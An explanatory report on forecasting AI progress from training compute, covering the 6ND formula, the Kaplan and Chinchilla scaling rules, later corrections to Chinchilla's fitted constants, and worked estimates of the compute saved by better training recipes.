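# Forecasting AI progress when the rules for training models change

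## How a forecast gets from computing power to AI ability

Compute-based forecasting estimates when AI systems will reach some level of ability. It starts from the growth in the computing power that developers use to train them, and applies a rule to convert that growth into ability. In 2020 forecasters treated one such rule as settled. This was a recommendation on how to use a given amount of computing power to train a language model. A different recommendation replaced it two years later, and developers have changed their practice several times since. A forecaster could predict the growth of computing power correctly and still get the date wrong, because the ability gained from the same computing power had changed.

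### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

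Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues gave an approximation for it that researchers still use:

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To predict the token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many, or four per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

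Take GPT-3, the model that OpenAI presented in 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens (own arithmetic):

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) uses the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters and calculates 3.14 × 10²³ operations. It leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which are typically less than 10% of the total.

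Some newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the model's parameters, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) therefore puts its training compute at 1.3 × 10²⁴. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about thirty times too much (own arithmetic: 400 / 13 ≈ 31).

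The formula depends only on the product of N and D, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 750 billion tokens would take exactly as much compute to train as GPT-3 (own arithmetic: 70 × 750 = 175 × 300 = 52,500). Real models with similar training compute can differ far more in parameters and tokens. *UberWeb* lists Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 3.7 × 10²³ operations. That is slightly more than GPT-3, although Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of the parameters and was trained on 120 times the tokens. Training compute alone would therefore suggest that the two models are nearly the same.

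### Loss and the training recipe

The pretraining loss gives the first sign of whether a division between N and D is a good one. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. To calculate it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages over the test text. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it one tenth scores 2.30, so lower is better. Some writers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats perplexity and loss as equivalent.

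A scaling law is a formula that gives a model's loss from its parameters, training tokens or compute. Researchers train many models of different sizes, record the losses, fit a curve and extend it to sizes nobody has trained yet. In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, provided there is plenty of data. Ten times the training compute multiplies it by about 0.89 (this report's calculation from their exponent, 10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89). These are small improvements, but the relation with compute held over eight orders of magnitude, which made forecasting from compute attractive.

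Their compute curve comes with a condition, though. It holds for a model of the optimal size for its compute, with enough data to go with it. Whoever reads a loss off the curve has already assumed a particular way of dividing compute between N and D. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study known by the name of its model Chinchilla, fitted a formula that keeps the two apart:

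L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to their results. If D stays fixed, increasing N does not reduce the third term, so a developer who uses all new compute to make the model larger gets smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

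The training recipe is the set of choices about how to use compute: model size, amount of data, later stages of training, and the compute a finished model uses to produce answers (its inference compute). A recipe is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but developers often have other goals. Kaplan and colleagues calculated a compute-optimal recipe in 2020 and noted that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than it recommended, because of hardware constraints.

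### The links of the chain

Written out in full, a compute-based forecast has seven stages:

money → chips → training compute → parameters and tokens → loss → ability → effects in the world

The forecaster estimates what companies will spend, how many operations a dollar buys and how long a training run lasts, and multiplies these to get training compute. A recipe divides the compute between model size (N) and training data (D), and a scaling law gives the loss for that N and D. Another rule relates the loss to what the model can do, and a further one relates the model's abilities to effects such as jobs, research or harm. Many forecasts skip stages. Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, went straight from compute to ability, using the human brain as one yardstick for how much compute would be enough. A forecast that skips a stage still makes an assumption about it, but the assumption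 is harder to find.

Almost every step of the forecast depends on the training recipe. To get from chips to training compute, for example, the forecaster has to assume how long companies will use their chips to train one large model instead of running experiments, training smaller models or serving paying customers. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, points out that Cotra's forecast left this factor out.

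What counts as training compute also depends on the recipe. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes answers to problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good ones. The 6ND formula omits this stage when D is the number of pretraining tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds it separately for one common method. Each token of a generated answer takes 2N operations to write, 2N to compare with a reference copy of the model, and the usual 6N to learn from, for a total of 10N, or 8N without a reference copy. If a forecaster extends a series of 6ND estimates past the point where developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, the later estimates will omit a larger share of training compute than the earlier ones.

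The next step, from training compute to parameters and tokens, is the training recipe in its simplest form, and it is the step that changed in 2022. The step after that predicts loss from parameters and tokens, using constants fitted to particular experiments. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their constants depend on the vocabulary and on how text is split into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. A scaling law describes the particular body of text and training method it was fitted to.

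The step from loss to ability is probably the least reliable. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, even though models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code at that stage. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in ability. A forecaster who infers ability from loss is assuming typical amounts of later training and inference compute.

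Even the last arrow depends on the recipe, because the recipe affects the price of running the model. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, so the imaginary model with 70 billion parameters would need 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, compared with 3.5 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 (own arithmetic). It would cost the same to train, but its owner could run two and a half times as many copies on the same chips.

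### Effective compute and the arithmetic of dates

Forecasters usually summarize improvements in method as a single number. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress this way and also as the yearly gain in ability from a fixed amount of compute. Compute savings are more convenient for a forecast because forecasters can multiply them directly by growth in compute.

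Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. According to the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, those methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to do as well. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old methods to match the new ones, here 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains since some base year, so the 2026 model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ operations in 2025 terms.

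Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. By our calculation, this means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. They measured only pretraining, so the estimate excludes gains from later training and from better use of finished models.

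With effective compute in hand, the date follows from what Astral Codex Ten calls "simple division". If effective compute grows by a constant factor every year, then

years = ln(required growth) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The same essay quotes estimates, based on data from the research organisation Epoch AI, that training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and methods became 3.0 times as efficient each year, for a combined factor of 10.7 before rounding. Suppose an ability needs a thousand times today's effective compute. Growth in training compute alone would reach that level in ln 1,000 / ln 3.6 ≈ 5.4 years, and both together would reach it in ln 1,000 / ln 10.7 ≈ 2.9 years (own arithmetic). If the ability actually needed ten thousand times today's effective compute, the second estimate would increase by just under one year. An error in the yearly factor shifts the date by much more, and the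 shift grows with the distance to the target.

The formula also assumes that the yearly factor is constant. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption in their main model, which treats improvement in methods as a steady exponential. Actual progress may have been less even. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes long periods of small refinements separated by rare, large changes, and finds that the size of the gains depends heavily on the amount of training compute. Even an accurate average over a decade can therefore be a poor predictor of the next three years.

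### Level shifts and slope changes

A new training recipe can change a trend in two ways. It can cause a level shift, which is a one-time jump after which the trend continues at its old rate, or a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate.

A hypothetical example shows how a one-time jump and faster growth affect a forecast differently. Effective compute starts out growing fourfold a year. In the first case, a new recipe triples it overnight, and growth then continues at fourfold a year. In the second case, there is no jump, but growth speeds up to eightfold a year. The table shows how long it takes to reach a near target and a far one, calculated for this report with the formula above.

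| Case | Target: 10,000 times today's effective compute | Target: 100 million times |
|---|---|---|
| No change | ln 10⁴ / ln 4 = 6.6 years | ln 10⁸ / ln 4 = 13.3 years |
| Level shift (threefold jump) | ln(10⁴/3) / ln 4 = 5.9 years | ln(10⁸/3) / ln 4 = 12.5 years |
| Slope change (4 to 8 a year) | ln 10⁴ / ln 8 = 4.4 years | ln 10⁸ / ln 8 = 8.9 years |

The level shift brings both dates forward by ln 3 / ln 4 ≈ 0.8 years. The slope change shortens the wait by a third, however long the wait is. A forecaster who mistakes a level shift for a slope change will therefore be badly wrong about distant targets but only slightly wrong about near ones.

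A jump and a faster trend are hard to tell apart early on. In the example, the jump gives more effective compute at first. After about 19 months effective compute has grown 27-fold in both cases, and from then on the faster trend is ahead (own arithmetic: 3 × 4^t = 8^t gives t = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.58 years). One or two new models therefore aren't enough to show which has happened. A recipe can also produce both a jump and a faster trend, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

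### The changes since 2020

- 2020: Kaplan and colleagues advise developers to put most additional compute into larger models.
- 2022: Hoffmann and colleagues find that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion.
- 2023 to 2024: developers turn to overtraining, which means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size, usually to make it cheaper to run; Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the excess at up to 100 times for today's leading models.
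- 2024 onward: developers move compute into reinforcement learning and answering time, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, rises by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning.
- 2026: the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models starts to fall about seven times faster than before, with a break that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, place in February.

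## The change from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's

The 2020 and 2022 studies both examine how a developer should divide additional compute between a larger model and more training tokens. Their recommendations differ greatly, and by 2022 several companies had spent large training budgets following the 2020 recommendation.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They varied the models' shape, the length of text a model sees at once, and the batch size, which is the number of tokens processed between adjustments of the parameters. Most runs used the same schedule of 250,000 adjustments, which would take about 131 billion tokens to complete. For each amount of compute, they then looked for the model size with the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. (The exponents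 must sum to one because C ≈ 6ND.) Larger models learned more from each token, so reaching a given loss with the least compute meant training a very large model and stopping early, with the loss still about 10% above where it would have settled. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, put both exponents at about 0.5. For a developer with 100 times more compute, the two rules give (own arithmetic):

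- Kaplan's rule: 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times the parameters and 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times the tokens
- Chinchilla's rule: 100^0.5 = 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens

With 10,000 times more compute, Kaplan's rule gives about 830 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens, while Chinchilla's gives 100 times as many of each.

### Three estimates of the best model size

The DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponents in three ways.

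"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. First, the researchers trained models of various sizes, each for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. They found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute and fitted a curve through those runs. Second, they fixed the compute at nine levels between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and varied the model size, so that larger models were trained on fewer tokens. At each level, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, which they took as the best. Third, they fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and calculated the best size from it.

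| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Best run at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

They repeated the second method on another collection of web text and on computer code, and got 0.50 and 0.53 for the parameters.

The Chinchilla team also tested the two rules against each other at 10²¹ operations. Kaplan's rule gave 4.68 billion parameters and Chinchilla's gave 2.86 billion, a difference of only 1.6 times. The team trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, took 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train, 576 times as many. Extended that far, Kaplan's rule gives 4.68 × 576^0.73 ≈ 480 billion parameters and Chinchilla's gives 2.86 × 576^0.5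 ≈ 69 billion, a sevenfold difference (own arithmetic). An error in the exponent therefore has little effect near the scale of the experiments but a large one far from it, where forecasters apply the rule.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The three estimates implied that the best model for the same compute would have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and called it Chinchilla.

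Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, which has exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%.

In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score that any model would reach. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Gopher had already beaten the 2022 forecast, and Chinchilla beat the 2023 forecast more than a year early with about the same compute as Gopher. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute DeepMind would use could have missed Chinchilla's 7.6-point gain over Gopher.

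Some of Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher came from changes other than the new division between size and data. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), higher-precision copies of the parameters during training, and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. In a side experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, the optimizer and precision changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla and Gopher were also the only two comparable runs at large scale. The main evidence for the new rule is therefore the 400 smaller models, with Chinchilla as a check that the extrapolation from them was in the right direction.

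### The loss formula and its constants

The third estimate matters most to forecasters, because the formula predicts a loss for any combination of N and D. It also shows where the exponents come from. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), and the loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, a 1% larger model lowers the size penalty by as much as the 1% cut in tokens raises the data penalty. Solving for N gives

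N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. If β is smaller than α, tokens should grow faster than parameters.

The constants that DeepMind published contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they extracted 240 training runs from a scatter plot in the DeepMind paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula.

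| Constant | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The published β had been rounded from 0.2849, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The larger problem was that the fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have summed them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. One of the DeepMind study's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the original paper gave a strangely narrow interval for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu's team calculated that an estimate this precise would have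 taken some 600,000 training runs.

The correction has practical consequences. At Chinchilla's compute, the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants give about 20, in line with the other two methods. They also show what was wrong with Gopher (own arithmetic, in the order E, size penalty, data penalty):

- Gopher: 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 ≈ 2.00
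- Chinchilla: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. Chinchilla was smaller, which raised the loss somewhat, but it was trained on more data, which lowered the loss by more. Its penalties for limited size and limited data were almost equal.

The standard error on B is more than half of B itself. Standard errors also don't fully convey how loosely the data determine the constants, or how much a distant forecast depends on which fitted curve is used. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the ones the usual procedure finds. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the data set, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for the same loss.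 Part of this spread arose because the usual procedure stopped short of the best possible fit on all four sets. But on an artificial data set, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two rules to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. A model stopped early on that schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there. This explanation is plausible. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but they didn't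 test whether it changes the exponent.

Two teams went back to the question in 2024. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, noticed that the two studies counted parameters differently. A language model has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. The 2020 study left this table out of N and out of the compute, because the curves looked cleaner without it, while the 2022 study counted everything. In a large model the difference is tiny. In a small one the table can be most of the model. By the approximation that Pearce and Song fitted to DeepMind's models,

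total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the table. For N = 1 million, the table adds 4.7 million parameters, so it makes up 83% of the model. For N = 1.5 billion it makes up about 3.5% (own arithmetic).

In very small models, the embedding table makes up almost all of the total parameter count, so the total grows only as the cube root of N, the count without the table. The size penalty therefore falls with N at a third of its usual exponent, α/3 instead of α. Putting α/3 into the formula for how the best size grows with compute gives an exponent of 0.366 / (0.348/3 + 0.366) ≈ 0.76, while the same constants give 0.51 for large models (own arithmetic). Someone who experiments with small models and leaves out the table will find that size should grow much faster than data, even if Chinchilla's rule is exactly right.

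To check this over the range of sizes in the 2020 study, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models of up to 1.58 billion parameters. When they counted parameters as the 2020 study had, the curves gave an exponent of 0.78 with the formula's corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They then trained five real models, all under 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embedding table and 0.74 when they didn't. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

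Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) worked at a much larger scale in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using over 900 training runs and models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 set-up, then made changes one after another, measuring the exponent each time on two collections of web text.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
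| Close copy of the 2020 study | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first correction, which counts the compute used by a model's last layer, is close to the one Pearce and Song proposed. The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so it is about as large as the embedding table. Leaving it out understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the experiment and by up to 90% for the smallest.

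The second has to do with the warmup period at the start of training, when developers slowly raise the learning rate. In the 2020 study, the warmup lasted 3,000 adjustments, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The best training length for a small model was often no longer than the warmup, so small models needed extra tokens to get past it. This made them seem to need more data than they did. Since larger models didn't have this problem, the best number of tokens seemed to grow very slowly with compute.

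DeepMind's own explanation, which concerns learning-rate decay, comes third and accounts for only about 0.03 of the gap. In the last row, Porian and colleagues keep the learning rate constant after warmup and still arrive at Chinchilla's exponent. Decay lowered the loss substantially but didn't much change the best division of compute between model size and data.

The last correction was to the batch size. At half a million tokens per adjustment, a small model at its best training length gets only a few hundred adjustments, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues instead chose a batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting to suit each model.

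The table starts well above the published 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed the batch-size problem. Their raw exponent was 0.88, and they reduced it to 0.73 with a calculated correction. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but put the other two mistakes back, they got 0.717. The uncounted last layer and the long warmup therefore account for almost all of the gap between 0.73 and about 0.5. Both mistakes distort results most in small models and matter less as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues measured their own results correctly, but they extended to large models a pattern that was partly a property of small ones.

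### How far the newer rule holds

Given this history, it is fair to ask whether Chinchilla's rule could fail in the same way. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model dimensions listed beside them. They fitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio was always about 20 tokens per parameter.

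They then deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, but the ratio stayed constant across levels of compute. Random noise mostly made the estimates less certain. Two kinds of error were worse because they made the best ratio rise or fall with compute: adding a fixed number to every count, and adding a bias that grew or shrank with model size. Leaving out the embedding table causes this more harmful kind of error, since the table holds a large share of a small model's parameters but a tiny share of a large one's.

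All these tests kept the formula itself, which may be the weaker point. In DeepMind's formula the size penalty and the data penalty simply add up, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two grids with over 500 training runs between them, and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. The 2020 formula did have such an interaction between N and D. They put it back with one extra exponent, k:

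L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this reduces to DeepMind's formula. On Meta's own grid, the new version cut the average error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other grid it barely helped with the most distant runs (2.5% to 2.3%), though it did better on nearer ones. The old formula is accurate in the middle of a grid but inaccurate at the edges, where a model has very little or very much data for its size. Developers moved toward the high-data edge when they began overtraining small models. At the compute of today's largest models, the two formulas' estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter differ by a factor of 100.

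Several teams, using different methods and data, have reproduced the finding that data should grow roughly in step with model size. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain at scales far beyond the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the trend in their best model sizes curved slightly downwards at high compute, so even smaller models than they recommended might be optimal.

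### Why the mistake lasted two years

Cleo Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, pointed out that believing a mistaken scaling law can keep people from discovering the mistake. People who believe that more data wastes compute don't train large models on more data, so they never find out that it would have helped.

The 2020 paper has a formula that shows how strong this effect was. For compute-efficient training it gives

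D ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ × (C/2)^0.26

with C in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 took about 3,630 of these, so the formula gives about 280 billion tokens, and OpenAI used 300 billion. For Gopher it gives about 330 billion, and DeepMind used 300 billion. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have made sense under this formula only for a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 260 times Gopher's compute (own arithmetic). Meanwhile models kept growing. Megatron-Turing NLG, which came after GPT-3, had three times its parameters (530 billion) and slightly fewer tokens (270 billion).

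Not everyone followed Kaplan's rule closely. Nardo looked at 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 and found that parameters grew about 3.0-fold a year and tokens 2.3-fold, a trend between Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's. Kaplan's rule would have given 4.1 and 1.7 for the same growth in compute (own arithmetic from Nardo's growth rates). But nearly all the largest models, which could have shown the rule's mistake most clearly, were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

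Nardo's argument explains why nobody found the mistake by accident, but not why nobody found it through a deliberate check, which would have taken little compute. One full set of runs by Porian and colleagues took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations, and the search for good optimizer settings took another 2.04 × 10²⁰. Together that is about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute (own arithmetic). However, Porian and colleagues already knew that something was wrong, while a laboratory in 2020 would have had to use compute to check a result that most people in the field accepted.

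### What a careful forecaster could have seen

The most serious of several warnings in the 2020 paper was a contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues described openly. They had one law for how the loss falls with compute and another for how it falls when data is the limit. Under the compute law, the loss falls as C^−0.05. But the data grows so slowly under their recipe that, by the data law, the loss can fall only as about C^−0.03. At some point the compute law must therefore predict a lower loss than the data can support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that their laws must break down there or earlier. They thought that point was still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 appeared the same year, and its compute, size and data were all within the range of uncertainty.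 A forecaster who compared the two papers in 2020 would have seen that the rule was already in use at a scale where Kaplan and colleagues expected it might fail.

The 2020 paper's review of related work also cites a contrary result from 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues found that data should grow faster than model size. This disagreement is a good reason to keep both possibilities open. In their list of caveats, Kaplan and his colleagues say that they had no solid theory behind any of their laws and hadn't tried higher learning rates for short runs, the runs their advice depended on.

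A reader with technical knowledge could have learned more from the 2020 paper. Porian and colleagues note that the warmup problem is visible in one of its graphs, where the best number of training steps is often close to or below 3,000. The largest model in the study, whose size was also public, had 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was an extrapolation by a factor of more than 100.

Nobody could have worked out from these signs that the exponent was close to 0.5, but they were reason enough to treat 0.73 as one estimate among several. A forecaster in 2021 who had repeated the calculation with parameters and tokens growing at the same rate would have included something close to Chinchilla's recipe among the possible outcomes, a year before DeepMind published it.

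## How much computing power a better recipe saves

A forecaster in 2021 who allowed for a different division between model size and data would still have had to guess how much the change was worth. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. For a change of scaling rule, the calculation goes like this:

1. Choose an amount of training compute, C, and divide it between parameters and tokens as the old rule advises.
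2. Put the resulting N and D into a loss formula to get the loss the model would reach.
3. Find the smallest amount of compute, C′, that reaches the same loss under the new rule.
4. Divide C by C′.

Ho and colleagues estimated this saving for the change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's in an appendix to their 2024 study. They found a gain of a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They stopped at PaLM because Google had probably trained it before the new rule came out, while OpenAI was unlikely to have trained GPT-4 without a better understanding of scaling. PaLM had 1.44 training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

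### PaLM worked by hand

Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, which took 6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.53 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepMind's published constants give this loss (own arithmetic, here and in the rest of the example):

- size penalty: 406.4 / (540 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 0.042
- data penalty: 410.7 / (780 × 10⁹)^0.28 ≈ 0.192
- loss: 1.69 + 0.042 + 0.192 ≈ 1.924

The two penalties add up to 0.234, and nearly all of that comes from too little data. The cheapest model with the same loss has the same total penalty but divides it differently. At the optimum αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the size penalty must be β/(α+β), or 45%, of the total. That makes it 0.1056 and the data penalty 0.1283. Solving for N and D gives

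N = (406.4 / 0.1056)^(1/0.34) ≈ 35 billion parameters

D = (410.7 / 0.1283)^(1/0.28) ≈ 3.3 trillion tokens

This model needs about 7.0 × 10²³ operations, so the saving is a factor of 2.53 × 10²⁴ / (7.0 × 10²³) ≈ 3.6, close to the 4 in the appendix. But the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues change the result a good deal.

| Constants | PaLM's loss | Cheapest model with that loss | Its compute | Saving |
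|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.924 | 35 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.0 × 10²³ | 3.6 times |
| Published, unrounded | 1.904 | 49 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 8.8 × 10²³ | 2.9 times |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.950 | 117 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 times |

The three losses are within 3% of each other, but the saving falls by half because loss responds weakly to compute. With the published constants, the avoidable part of the loss falls only as C^−0.15 even under the best recipe, so converting a ratio of avoidable losses into a ratio of compute means raising it to the power of 6.5. If Google had spent PaLM's compute in the best way, the loss would have been lower by 0.042 with the published constants or 0.012 with the corrected ones, and either difference would be easy to overlook on a graph of losses.

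The corrected constants fit the data better, so 1.7 is the more credible figure, though it may be somewhat low. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit because their losses were far above what the formula predicts. These runs had the least data for their size, under 0.4 tokens per parameter. PaLM also had little data for its size, though not that little, and the formula is least reliable for such models.

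Nardo made a similar calculation in 2022 and concluded that about 75% of PaLM's training budget, or $9 million out of $12 million, had been wasted. The calculation used 585 billion for the size of the training data, which is apparently a count of words, since it is exactly three quarters of PaLM's 780 billion tokens. Using the number of tokens instead only lowers the waste to 72%, but also replacing the constants lowers it to 42%, or about $5 million.

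### Savings that grow with scale

The saving also depends on how much compute the developer has. An appendix to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from MIT led by Hans Gundlach, gives a formula for this. It treats Chinchilla's loss formula as true and supposes that a developer follows Kaplan's rule to the letter:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

The next table applies it at three amounts of compute (own arithmetic).

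| Training compute | Model under Kaplan's rule | Saving, published constants | Saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 3.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 2.3 trillion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 26 times | about 10 times |

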